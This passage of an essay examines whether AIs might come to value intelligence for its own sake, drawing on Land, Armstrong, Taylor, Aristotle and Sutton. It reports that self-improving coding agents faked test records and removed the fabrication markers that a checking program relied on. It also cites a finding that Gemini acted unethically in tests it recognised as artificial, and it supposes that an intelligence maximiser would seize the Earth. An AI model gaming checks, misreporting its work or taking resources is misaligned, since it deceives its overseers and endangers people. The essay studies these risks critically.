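### Waiting for a colder universe

The remaining reason to leave matter alone is that it might support more computing later. Sandberg and colleagues proposed this to explain why nobody has seen any aliens. By Landauer's formula, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature, and the universe is cooling as it expands. The faint radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its lowest useful temperature, roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A joule will then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. By that calculation, the Earth's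 mass could power more computing in the far future than the whole observable universe could today.

They suggest that advanced civilisations are *aestivating*, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. A civilisation that could pause its own thinking wouldn't experience the wait. It wouldn't wait forever, because the universe eventually stops cooling. It might resume thinking before then, in about 270 billion years, when the universe reaches a hundred-millionth of a kelvin. Below that temperature, quantum effects cause most memory errors, and further cooling doesn't prevent them. By then, a unit of energy would allow about 300 million times as much computation as it does today.

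This wouldn't make an intelligence maximiser harmless. In the proposal, a civilisation expands to secure its raw materials before it goes to sleep. An AI that followed this plan would first take the Earth, or at least make sure that nobody else could use it.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that there is no reason to wait. Bennett is the physicist who showed that computers can run reversibly. In their view, Sandberg and colleagues assumed that a computer has to dump its *entropy*, or disorder, into the radiation of empty space. It could instead put the disorder into anything nearby that is still orderly enough to absorb some, such as a hot object beside a cold one. An engine that runs on the difference in temperature can erase bits until the two objects are equally warm. Erasing one bit uses up one bit of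 order, whatever the temperature of space, both today and in a trillion years.

Waiting helps only after the AI has used up every such difference, when all it has left is a store of evenly warm matter in a cooling universe. The number of bits that it can then erase is

$$N = \frac{C\,(x - 1 - \ln x)}{k \ln 2}$$

where C is the amount of heat that the matter holds per degree, and x is the temperature of the matter divided by the temperature of space. If the matter is 10 times as warm as space, the bracket comes to 6.7. If the AI waits until the matter is 1,000 times as warm, it comes to 992, so patience pays about 148 times over.

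Even at that stage, according to Bennett and colleagues, the AI could instead build a large insulated box and trap some of today's radiation in it. As the universe cooled, the trapped radiation would stay relatively warm, and the AI could run an engine on the temperature difference. It could keep doing this as long as it could find matter for more boxes. They conclude that a civilisation has no reason to wait while any matter it can reach is still outside its control or not fully used. They see the cooling of the universe as an additional reason to seize matter, even matter that is cold and inert.

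Their reply is convincing about the present, when the universe is full of hot stars and cold planets. They are less sure about the far future, since both sides use simple models that leave out much of what an expanding universe does. But the reply removes the main physical reason for an intelligence maximiser to wait. It also suggests a reason to hurry, because a star that shines into empty space adds disorder to radiation that the AI doesn't control. That loss would be slow, since Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its whole life.

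## How could an AI come to have this goal?

Özkural drew up his list of goals with a designer in mind, so his AI seeks intelligence because someone gave it that goal. An AI might also develop the goal without being given it, by reflecting on what it wants, by competing with other AIs, or as a side effect of training. The philosopher Nick Land makes the boldest claim, that a truly advanced AI could hardly end up with any other final goal.

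### Could it reason its way there?

Land made his argument in short posts on his blog, Xenosystems. He starts from Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which Omohundro regarded as means to other goals. In *Against Orthogonality*, which Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land replies that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". In his view, every terminal value found in nature came about through the "hypertrophy", or overgrowth, of an instrumental value. On this view, the love of food, status or justice began as a way of surviving and reproducing, and then outgrew its use.

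Land argues in *More Thought* that "Intelligence, to become anything, has to be a value for itself". Nobody thinks without some drive to think, he reasons, so a mind can't become highly intelligent unless it wants to. In *Stupid Monsters*, he rejects the idea of a superintelligent paperclip maker. He argues that a mind that could redesign itself would also examine its own purposes, and wouldn't keep serving such a silly one. His evidence is that evolution shaped human brains to spread human genes but didn't keep them to that purpose.

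Pollack accepts that Land may be right about nature, but objects that Land can't know that a search for purposes outside nature would fail. Land's conclusion doesn't follow even if nature is all there is. A taste for sugar helped human ancestors find ripe fruit, but people who learn this still like cake for its own sake. If means become ends when they outgrow their original purpose, nature has produced many ends, and most of them, such as music and friendship, aren't on Omohundro's list. The evidence from evolution has the same problem. It suggests that a mind can escape the goal that shaped it, but people have taken up many different goals, and few have made their own intelligence the purpose of their lives.

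A mind may well need a drive to think, but that drive can be a means to another goal. A chess AI would have one because thinking helps it win games. If it considered rewriting itself to want intelligence instead of chess, it would judge the plan by its current goal. It would predict that the new version would win fewer games, so it would not make the change.

This is the reply that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis suggests. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis in three steps:

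1. Superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. In theory, AIXI is an example, because its designer can change what counts as a reward and leave the rest of the formula as it is. Armstrong argues that physically possible agents can have almost any goal too.
2. If people can build AIs as capable as themselves, they can give those AIs a very wide range of goals.
3. The same is true of any superintelligence that people could build, whether directly or with the help of other AIs.

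Armstrong also argues that anyone who denies the thesis has to believe there is at least one goal that no highly capable AI could be built to pursue, even if a whole civilisation spent a million years trying. That is hard to believe about making paperclips, because if an AI could answer any question about engineering, people could ask it how to make the most paperclips and connect the answers to a factory.

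Armstrong's argument works against the claim that reason *forces* an AI to want intelligence, but it doesn't show which goals are likely. Land's supporters can therefore accept that a brilliant AI devoted to making paperclips is possible and still predict that none will ever exist, as *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* does in defending Land's position.

### Goals that move as a mind grows

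The essay draws on the *obliqueness thesis* of the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who argues that growing intelligence tends to change an agent's goals but does not lead all agents to the same ones. She thinks that Land and his opponents are both wrong. If goals were orthogonal to intelligence, making an AI more intelligent would not change its goals. If they were "diagonal", as Land thinks, all minds would approach the same goals as they became more intelligent.

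One of her reasons is that an agent has to express its goal in terms of what it thinks exists. Suppose an AI wants to please the gods and then concludes that there are none. It might decide to please priests, to preserve temples, or to do nothing. Its old goal wasn't specific enough to determine which. A cleverer AI revises its picture of the world more often, so it has to make more of these choices.

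Another reason is that beliefs and values are hard to separate. Anna thinks there is a 20% chance of rain, and she minds getting soaked four times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing. Ben thinks there is a 50% chance, and he minds both equally. Multiplying each probability by how much the outcome matters gives

$$0.2 \times 4 = 0.8 \times 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5 \times 1$$

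so both of them are exactly undecided about taking an umbrella, and anything that tips one of them will tip the other. Nobody could tell from their behaviour who was the pessimist and who hated getting wet. In the same way, what looks like a fixed value in an AI may be partly a belief, and beliefs change as a mind learns.

Taylor's main model is *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market whose traders are computer programs. Some statements can never be proved or refuted, and reasoners using the method may reach different probabilities for these. But nobody can tell in advance which statements those are, and the market keeps revising their probabilities as it learns. Taylor thinks an advanced AI's values would behave similarly. She guesses that values are only about three degrees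 away from Land's diagonal, but admits it isn't clear what that number would measure.

Her reasons are informal, and the umbrella example shows only that an observer can't separate beliefs from values. The AI's program might still store them separately. The point about changing concepts is more persuasive, and it applies to an intelligence maximiser too. "Intelligence" could mean a high Legg-Hutter score, accurate prediction or knowledge, and an AI that began with a vague wish for intelligence would have to choose among them as it learned how they differ. The goal might therefore be no more stable than a desire for paperclips.

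### Would competition favour it?

Land has another argument, which doesn't depend on what an AI thinks about its goals. He claims that an AI using its intelligence to improve itself will outcompete one that serves "any other goals whatsoever". If he is right, AIs might start out with different goals, but eventually only those whose goal is intelligence would be left.

The obvious reply is that an AI with any goal can improve itself as a means to that goal. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) describes this as the standard view. Like the squiggle maker described earlier, a paperclip maker could put off production until it had beaten its rivals, so wanting paperclips would not put it at a disadvantage before then.

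An impatient paperclip maker would fall behind an intelligence maximiser, but not very far. Suppose that whatever an AI reinvests doubles in a year, and that the paperclip maker uses 1% of its resources on paperclips each year while the intelligence maximiser reinvests everything. After 53 years, long enough to grow from the power of today's data centres to the Sun's whole output, the intelligence maximiser would be about 1.7 times as large. But a paperclip maker that had started one year earlier would still be ahead, so luck and timing could matter more than the goal.

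*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* offers a subtler version of Land's argument. An AI that wants paperclips has to keep translating between physics and the human concept of a paperclip. It has to protect that concept each time its understanding of the world changes, and it has to refuse changes to itself that would make it more effective but less devoted to paperclips. The essay suggests that in a ruthless race, these disadvantages could decide which AI wins.

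The translation itself would probably take few resources. If it took a millionth of the AI's resources each year, the AI would be only about 0.005% smaller after 53 years than a rival that didn't do it. Protecting its goal while it builds cleverer versions of itself could slow the AI's growth far more. Salib argues that AIs may hold back from improving themselves because the improved version might not share their goals, which is much the same reason that people worry about building AI. If a careful AI checks each new version and this makes every doubling take 10% longer, it doubles about 48 times while a careless AI doubles 53 times, and it ends up about 1/28 the size.

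An AI that doesn't check what its successors want wouldn't necessarily produce intelligence maximisers, though, because it can't be sure that they want intelligence either. If it wants them to keep improving, it has to check that they want to, which takes as much work as the paperclip maker's checks. Land's best answer is that competition would replace this checking, because lines of AIs that stopped improving would lose to lines that didn't.

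Even then, competition may not favour the greatest possible intelligence. A reader of the essay pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever. Small AIs that needed few resources to copy themselves and took useful tricks from each other might beat a few brilliant ones by being fast, numerous and varied. The essay's author answered that ants aren't competing with people to rule the universe, and that people could wreck the ants' environment whenever they liked. That is a fair point about ants, but it doesn't show that a quick AI that uses few resources would lose to a thoughtful one that uses many. *Paperclips can't fight back* predicts that thinking machines specialised for local conditions will win, partly because they can make routine decisions with algorithms that need less computation. Competition of that kind would favour only as much intelligence as is worth the resources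 it uses, as with Bostrom's sea squirt.

Competition can also end. Natural selection needs a population, differences between its members and time for the less successful to die out. If one AI gained control of everything while it still wanted paperclips, no rivals would be left to outcompete it. The essay accepts that this is the crux, and replies that keeping control would take a lot of intelligence, because the AI would have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats it had never imagined. Yet an AI that wanted intelligence only as a means could do all of that too. It would have to stay intelligent, but it could spend any remaining resources on paperclips.

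The essay lists two findings that would count against its view: capable models keeping the exact goals of their training while their understanding of the world changed radically, and AIs with narrow goals regularly beating intelligence-seeking AIs in complex environments. Human experience is mixed on the first. Physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics, but losing a belief in God can change what someone lives for. The essay treats the growth of human ambitions as support for its view. An urge to explore the next valley became a project to map the oldest light in the universe, and a desire for status led to rockets and abstract mathematics. But the same ambitions also led to yachts and football, so they don't clearly lead towards intelligence.

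### When a means becomes an end

Land's remark about hypertrophy makes more sense as a description of training. Developers reward an AI for results, and the AI can come to seek whatever helps it get results for its own sake.

A simple learning rule shows how this works. Many systems that learn from rewards keep an estimate of how good each situation is. After each step, they move that estimate part of the way towards the value of what came next. Suppose that a repair robot earns 1 point for fixing a machine and can do so only after reading the manual, and that it moves its estimates halfway each time. Reading the manual never earns a point directly, but its estimated value rises with each successful repair:

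$$0 \;\rightarrow\; 0.5 \;\rightarrow\; 0.75 \;\rightarrow\; 0.875$$

The robot now seeks out manuals. If manuals stopped helping while it was still learning, the estimate would fall from 0.875 to 0.44, then 0.22, then 0.11, and the robot would stop seeking them out. But if its developers ended its training when the estimate was 0.875, nothing would lower the estimate afterward, and the robot would keep looking for manuals even where there was nothing to fix.

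A robot like this has a habit rather than a considered goal, and a cleverer one might notice that the manuals had become useless. More generally, training can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour. If learning more always helped an AI during training, an AI that wanted to learn would earn the same rewards as one that wanted to succeed.

Knowledge and intelligence have an advantage over most goals that could arise in this way. When an AI trains on thousands of different tasks, understanding the problem helps in nearly all of them, whereas few involve paperclips. If training favours simple goals that fit many tasks at once, a desire to understand is more likely to arise than a desire for paperclips.

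Several features of training work against an AI developing this goal. Learning more isn't always helpful, because tasks have time limits and developers often penalise a model for thinking longer than it needs to. This teaches an AI to stop once it has learned enough. Training tasks also rarely let an AI expand the hardware it runs on. They reward it for looking things up, checking its work and thinking a problem through. A desire for those activities might one day grow into a desire for more hardware, but it might equally remain a desire for the activities themselves.

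*Instrumental Convergence* suggests a different path, in which an AI resembling today's language models would plausibly end up with many preferences about its own internal workings, and fully satisfying them could require bigger computers. The paper doesn't explain how training would produce such preferences. Such an AI wouldn't need to care about intelligence as such. If it wanted as many instances as possible of some internal pattern, it would want more room for them, which could look from the outside very much like wanting a larger mind.

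Human curiosity is the best evidence that a means can become an end. People do crosswords, learn dead languages and read about distant galaxies without thinking about what they will gain. But human curiosity competes with hunger, love and boredom, so it shows only that training could give an AI a desire for knowledge among other desires, not that it could produce an AI with no other goal.

### Does training on prediction make an AI want to predict?

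Language models seem the most likely systems to develop the goal Özkural described, because their developers first train them to predict text. A model reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training program then adjusts the model slightly to make the actual next word more probable. This repeats over trillions of words.

This makes a model good at predicting, but doesn't necessarily make it want to predict well. During this first stage of training, a language model can't choose actions that make its next observation easier to predict, as Ring and Orseau's agent does. The passage is already written, so the model's prediction doesn't change the next word. A desire to arrange easier passages would give the model no advantage, so the training procedure doesn't favour it.

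When a model writes, each word it produces becomes part of the text it reads next, so it could make what comes next easy to predict. A model that wanted only to predict well would write "the the the the" without end, and the surprise per word would drop almost to zero. Language models do occasionally get stuck in loops like this, mostly when software always picks the single most probable word. But we don't need a desire for easy predictions to explain these loops, because after a phrase has appeared five times, a sixth is a good guess. In normal use, models write varied text that is harder to predict, which is evidence that they don't seek easy predictions.

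Some researchers argued in 2026 that prediction still explains what language models do, even when they act as agents. On their account, a model works out what kind of situation it is in and produces the most coherent continuation, including predictions about itself, without a separate list of things it wants. An *action* is then a belief that comes true because the model holds it. For example, if a robot's arm follows its model's beliefs and the model believes "I will pick up that glass", the robot picks up the glass. A *goal* is an outcome the model expects that depends on its own actions. "I will have had a drink" can be a goal, but "the sun will rise" can't, because the sun will rise whatever the model does.

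The model has to predict itself because it deals with people who are predicting it. A chess player who has left a piece undefended may move quickly and appear relaxed so that the opponent won't look for the mistake. The player is modelling how the opponent sees them. Developers train language models to satisfy users, who have expectations about the model, so it has similar reasons to form a picture of itself.

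Supporters of this account cite a finding by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers that the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro model often recognised that a test was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. It did this more often when it took the test for a puzzle or a simulation than when it suspected a trap. Even when it thought it was being evaluated, it behaved unethically about 25% of the time. Supporters argue that a model with fixed preferences should prefer the same outcome whatever it thinks the setting is, while a model that continues the story it finds itself in should do whatever fits the story. *The Artificial Self* reports another experiment, in which changing the description of who the model was altered its behaviour about as much as changing the goal it was given.

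However, a simpler explanation for the evidence from Gemini is that it may have treated unethical acts in a simulation as harmless. Someone who would never shoot a stranger may do it happily in a video game because they believe that nobody gets hurt, and that doesn't mean they have no fixed preferences.

Ambitious goals are also a problem for this account. A ten-year-old who wants an Olympic medal doesn't expect to win one, so by this definition the medal isn't a goal. Supporters suggest that such a person has a built-in bias towards the belief "I will win", and that beliefs about training and diet adjust to fit it. They don't yet have a mathematical theory of how this would work. Also, a belief that stays fixed while everything else adjusts to it looks a lot like an ordinary goal.

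If this account is right, training on prediction is less likely to lead to Özkural's AI. A model would think by predicting without having prediction as a goal, just as people think by means of chemistry without having chemistry as a goal. But the model's picture of itself would matter a great deal. Its training text includes many stories, essays and forum posts about machines that want to become ever more intelligent. A model that took itself to be such a machine would expect to seek more intelligence, and on this account that expectation would be its goal.

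### Building it on purpose

The most direct way to get an intelligence maximiser is to build one. No one has done this, but several teams have built programs that rewrite themselves to raise a score.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, an idea from 2003, would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available for useful programs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. It then repeats a cycle:

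1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have had few offspring.
2. That agent studies records of its own failures and rewrites part of its code.
3. The new version attempts a set of programming problems.
4. If the new version still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Keeping weaker versions helps because some of them become ancestors of the best ones. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses real faults in public software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Newer models do far better without this method, but the gain is still striking because the language model inside the agent never changed. The agents improved the tools around it. For example, they learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing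 all of it, and to write several solutions and choose the best.

Some versions also cheated. One faked a record of passing tests that it had never run. The researchers then asked the system to reduce such fabrication, and scored it using markers in the records that showed when an agent had really used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the checking program could no longer detect fabrication.

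Nobody can calculate a Legg-Hutter score, so anyone who wanted to build an AI that maximises intelligence would have to use some test in its place. It might be easier for an AI that could rewrite itself to change the test than to become more intelligent, much as it is easier for Ring and Orseau's agent to program its delusion box than to understand the world. The AI might then do little more than protect its perfect score.

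Later systems come closer to making improvement itself the target. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), from a team that includes Schmidhuber, scores an agent by how well its descendants do. Suppose one agent solves 50% of the problems but its descendants average 48%, while another solves 45% and its descendants average 55%. The system would breed from the second, because it is better at producing improvement. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets an agent rewrite the procedure it uses to rewrite itself, which is a way around a limitation of the original system. In that system, becoming a better programmer automatically made an agent better at improving its own code, but getting better at other skills, such as reviewing scientific papers, did not.

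In all of these systems, the program that runs the search selects for better agents, but the agents themselves don't have that goal. The program is like a dog breeder who keeps the fastest greyhounds, whose greyhounds want to catch the hare and don't share the breeder's interest in speed. An agent in the archive follows an instruction to improve some code.

The same distinction applies to the companies that build AI. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's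 recent gains. Both articles are about how much AI helps with the work, not what the models want. A company can want more intelligent AI, for profit or for science, and use models that don't. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without any AI valuing intelligence for its own sake.

A model could pick up the goal from being trained to do AI research. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of tasks that each involve making another model perform better, and rewards it whenever the other model improves. The model would then be rewarded for increasing intelligence itself, rather than for something that intelligence helps it do. It might come to want more intelligent AI in general, or higher test scores, or simply to do the job its developers gave it. The developers would have trouble telling which, because a model with any of these goals would do the same good work until it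 had a chance to do something else.

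## Is more intelligence worth having as an end in itself?

An AI could come to want intelligence for its own sake even if intelligence isn't worth wanting that way. Özkural thought it wasn't, while Land thinks it is the only thing that is. Philosophers since Aristotle have counted knowledge among the things that are good in themselves. A more basic worry is that the goal has no content.

### A goal with nothing in it

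Suppose an AI counts as intelligent to the degree that it gets what it wants, and all it wants is to be intelligent. If it is intelligent, it has what it wants, which makes it intelligent. It could just as consistently be unintelligent, because it would then lack the only thing it wants. No other fact about the AI settles which description is true. The sentence "this sentence is true" has the same defect, since it could be true or false without contradiction.

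A miser who wants only money is a milder example. The miser has given up everything that made money worth collecting, but can still count it. An AI that wants only the ability to reach its goals has nothing to measure until it has some other goal.

The Legg-Hutter formula avoids the circularity because it scores an agent on the reward it would collect in every computable environment, and the environments set the rewards, whatever the agent wants. An AI that wants a high score therefore has the definite aim of becoming an agent that would do well in as many simple environments as possible.

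An AI whose only final goal was its own intelligence would ignore the reward for winning a chess game and spend the game working on its program. It would lose, and losing in such environments lowers its intelligence score. AIXI, which has the highest score, maximises only reward. To maximise its own intelligence, the AI would therefore have to turn itself into an agent that no longer had intelligence as a final goal.

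The formula also gives no reason to think that a high score is good. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that if you replace every reward r with 1 − r, an agent that seeks reward becomes one that avoids it, so getting the lowest possible score is just as hard as getting the highest. The same swap turns a world that rewards curing patients into one that rewards poisoning them, and adds only a few bits to its description. A high score therefore depends almost equally on skill at both. This neutrality is useful for comparing agents without judging their goals, but deciding what is worth having requires such a judgement.

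### Which programming language?

The formula weights each environment by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and that length depends on the programming language. In theoretical work, the language is that of a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter's definition works with any such machine, so anyone applying it must choose one.

The choice of description language hardly matters for prediction. If a translator between two languages takes 500 bits, the shortest description of anything is at most 500 bits longer in one than in the other. Changing the language therefore adds at most a fixed number of errors to the total that Solomonoff's method makes, however long it runs.

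Leike and Hutter prove that agents that act have no such protection. Their main construction works like this:

1. Pick any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing".
2. Imagine a world that looks perfectly normal while the agent follows the rule, but never rewards it again once it breaks the rule.
3. Choose a language in which this world has a very short description, so that it gets most of the weight.
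4. An AIXI that uses this language follows the rule, because it expects to lose everything otherwise.
5. Experience can't correct it, since the threatening world looks just like the normal one until the agent disobeys.

They call this a *dogmatic prior*. If the agent is 99% sure it is in the threatening world, it expects at most 1% of the maximum reward from disobeying, so it obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. The rigged language may not look extreme. At that level of belief, programs written in the ordinary language need only about seven extra bits to run in the rigged one, though describing the rigged language in the ordinary one takes more, because the description has to include the rule.

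AIXI, the most intelligent agent when measured in its own language, can therefore score close to the minimum in another. Any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum in some language. Leike and Hutter also describe a measure that gives 99.9% of the weight to a world in which one opening move leads to full reward forever and the other to none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending almost entirely on its first move.

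These languages are deliberately perverse, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude them. In 2010, Markus Müller tried ranking machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that no stable ranking exists. Allowing only languages with short translators to and from a standard machine would still require someone to choose that machine. Intelligence measures based on ordinary programming languages would probably agree for most agents, though this is a guess.

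A researcher comparing two chess programs can tolerate a score that depends on the choice of language. This dependence matters much more if the score is an AI's only goal, because the choice of language then determines which minds count as better. Designers would be choosing values while thinking of the choice as notation, and they couldn't settle it by appealing to the idea of intelligence.

Özkural's narrower definition treats intelligence as good prediction. Solomonoff's guarantee for prediction holds in every language, but only for a predictor that watches without acting, so this definition doesn't always remove the dependence on language. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. With the wrong language, it follows a rule that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. An agent that looks just one step ahead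 avoids this problem, because a threat about later steps can't influence it. An agent with plans for the solar system looks much further ahead, so it lacks that protection.

### Gandhi's pill

Land's case for intelligence doesn't depend on being able to measure it. He makes the case most fully in his post *Will-to-Think*, which starts from a well-known thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want that now. Writers on AI safety use the story to explain why an AI would protect its current goals.

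Land thinks the story avoids the real problem by letting Gandhi know in advance what the pill will do. In his version, the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent, and it may also change his values, perhaps radically, in ways he can't predict. He could understand the change only with the mind the pill would give him. Land calls the desire to take it the *will-to-think*, and says the choice depends on whether anything deserves more trust than intelligence when people decide how to act.

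Land argues that nothing outranks thought. Anyone who gives reasons for disagreeing is relying on thought to show that something outranks it, and there is no point in arguing with someone who has no reasons. He thinks that even agreeing to think about the question settles it. He adds that a better mind would be better at solving any problem, so people need superior intelligence to get whatever they want. He names this intelligence Pythia, after the oracle at Delphi, and concludes that "what we really want, is Pythia".

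That last step confuses a means with an end. Agents with many different goals may all have reason to seek more intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. If a superior mind would be the best way to cure a disease, someone who wants the cure has a reason to build the mind, but only for as long as the disease exists. A chess robot has the same kind of reason to improve its program, since a better program helps it win.

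The claim that refusing the pill means distrusting thought is also weak, because Gandhi can think about whether to take it. Suppose he expects to save 100 lives if he refuses, save 300 if he takes the pill and keeps his values, and cause 3,000 deaths if he takes it and loses them. He should take the pill if the chance of losing his values is below about 6%, and refuse if it is higher. Either way, he is acting on the best reasoning he has.

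Land could reply that Gandhi can't estimate the 6% because he can't foresee the change. But if Gandhi has no idea what the pill will do to his values, he has no reason to expect it to improve them either. It also matters how his values would change. If a more intelligent Gandhi would give up non-violence after finding a flaw in the case for it, his present self might well want to hear about the flaw. If the pill would instead damage the part of his brain that makes him care, his greater intelligence afterwards wouldn't make the change wise. Land's description of the pill covers both cases, but Gandhi would be trusting thought only in the first.

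In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) asks a similar question about a brain implant that raises your IQ but makes you want to kill your loved ones. He finds it plausible that nobody would want it, but he doubts that minds keep their goals as they grow more intelligent. People's goals often change dramatically as they learn, and he sees no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence. If he is right, Gandhi faces a milder form of Land's choice whenever he decides to learn something, because learning may also change his goals.

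Some of Land's readers think this supports him. They argue that thermostats, mosquitoes, rats, chimpanzees and people form a rough ladder of intelligence, and that curiosity grows at each step. Early humans couldn't have understood modern values, and modern people are glad that their ancestors didn't stop there. But almost any change passes this test. A Gandhi who had taken the original pill would be glad too, because he would judge the change by the values it gave him.

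Another reader objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a way to become cleverer that is less likely to disturb his values, or first work out what it would mean for values to improve. He might also take a quarter of a pill and wait. Defenders of Land answer that so much reflection would change him anyway. Perhaps it would, but he could stop and examine each change as it came, which he couldn't do with the pill.

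An essay published by Triple Ampersand (2025) puts more weight on this kind of checking. It argues that thinking can't control the course of history but can determine whether claims stay open to challenge and whether people can revise what they have done. It accuses people who invoke Land of giving this up for a creed in which "whatever wins is true because it wins". The criticism applies to the end of Land's post, where he turns from what people should trust to which side will win. Even if minds devoted to intelligence did beat all the others, that would show that they were strong but not that their goal was worth having.

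Land is right that it would be strange to protect a value by refusing ever to think about it. Most people trust their considered values more than their unexamined ones, so thinking is important as a way to test what they care about. It doesn't follow that they should care only about thinking.

### Knowledge as one good among several

Philosophers have made a better case for knowledge than Land makes for intelligence. In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that the best human life is one of contemplation. He says that contemplation uses the highest part of a person, the intellect, and that people can keep it up longer than any other activity. He adds that they love it for its own sake, since it produces nothing beyond itself.

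Aristotle would hardly have recognised an intelligence maximiser as a larger version of his philosopher. He says that happiness is an activity and not a capacity, because someone who slept through their whole life could still have a capacity, and a capacity is what a Legg-Hutter score measures. He also thinks that people who already know the truth spend their time more pleasantly than those who are still looking for it, whereas a maximiser is always still looking. And he says that contemplation needs few possessions and that they can even get in its way. An AI that contemplated in Aristotle's sense could be happy with one planet's worth of mathematics and a modest power supply.

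The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that knowledge is good in itself. He compared two worlds with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, but in one of them people understand the universe far better. Ross thought that nobody could doubt that this world is better, even though the extra knowledge makes its people neither happier nor kinder.

The argument holds everything else equal, but an intelligence maximiser would give up all the virtue and pleasure in the world for slightly more knowledge. Ross's comparison doesn't support that trade. Ross ranked virtue far above knowledge. He also thought that people have duties that don't come from producing good results, such as keeping promises, and that the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them, so a town's residents could still object to its being dismantled even if that would add to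 the world's knowledge.

Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) develops Aristotle's idea that a good life realises human nature. Hurka divides this into theoretical perfection (roughly, knowledge), practical perfection (success in worthwhile aims) and physical perfection. He explores the view that a balanced life is better than a lopsided one, so that a gain counts for more in whichever good a person has less of. Suppose that someone has 30 units of effort to divide among three goods, and that each good is worth the square root of the effort put into it. Putting everything into knowledge yields a total value of 5.5, while an even split yields 9.5. Someone who valued knowledge this way would pursue it seriously but also put effort into the other two goods.

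Ross and Hurka also rate knowledge of general principles above knowledge of isolated facts. The knowledge-seeking agent values every bit of information equally, so by their standard it would misjudge the knowledge it was built to pursue. Özkural's idealised scientist, who prizes theories that improve predictions in many fields, comes closer to their view.

Friedrich Nietzsche and William James both held that the value of truth depends on what it does for human life, so it isn't always worth pursuing. Ross's two worlds are a fair challenge to them, because most people prefer the world with more understanding. But Ross, Nietzsche and James would all object to an AI that destroyed human life to understand it better.

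### Who would welcome a more intelligent successor?

A few people in AI would accept minds that replace humanity, and some look forward to such minds. Their reasons differ, and most of these people value something other than intelligence alone.

Hugo de Garis, a former AI researcher, comes closest to treating intelligence as an end in itself. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicts a conflict between "Terrans", who want to keep people in charge, and "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines even at the risk of human extinction. He expected the war to kill billions, but he thinks it would be a "cosmic tragedy" if evolution stopped with humans, and he hopes for minds trillions of trillions of trillions of times more capable than people.

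It isn't clear what that number measures. A Legg-Hutter score can't exceed 1, so no mind could score 10³⁶ times as high as a person unless the person scored below 10⁻³⁶. The figure makes more sense as operations per second, which physics allows to grow enormously. But a fast computer can spend a billion years adding 1 and 1, and it is hard to see why the universe would be worse without that.

Richard Sutton, in *The future of AI*, describes AI as the universe's inevitable next big step, and says people should therefore embrace it with courage and pride. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which AIs learn from rewards. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why AIs or AI-enhanced humans will take over from people as they are now: no organisation speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence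 works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

Even if all four of these predictions come true, it doesn't follow that anyone should be proud of the result. Sutton has a separate reason for pride. He told Patel that the universe has had four great stages: dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now making designed beings. Until now, intelligent beings have come about by replication, and parents can make a child without understanding how a mind works. The makers of a designed mind would understand it and could therefore change it. Sutton values this understanding and the new possibilities it opens up. Today's language models don't yet fit his description, because developers train them instead of designing them piece by piece and can't explain much of what goes on inside them.

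Patel accepted the four predictions but was not reassured. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. When Sutton said he was open to change because the world is in a pretty bad state now, Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind was coming.

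Sutton thinks people should try to make the future go well, without feeling entitled to control it, and he wants any change to be voluntary instead of imposed. An AI that took the solar system apart without asking anyone would fail that condition, however intelligent it became. Sutton also thinks AIs can have moral claims. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that people should regard them as citizens in some settings, though he made an exception for self-driving cars.

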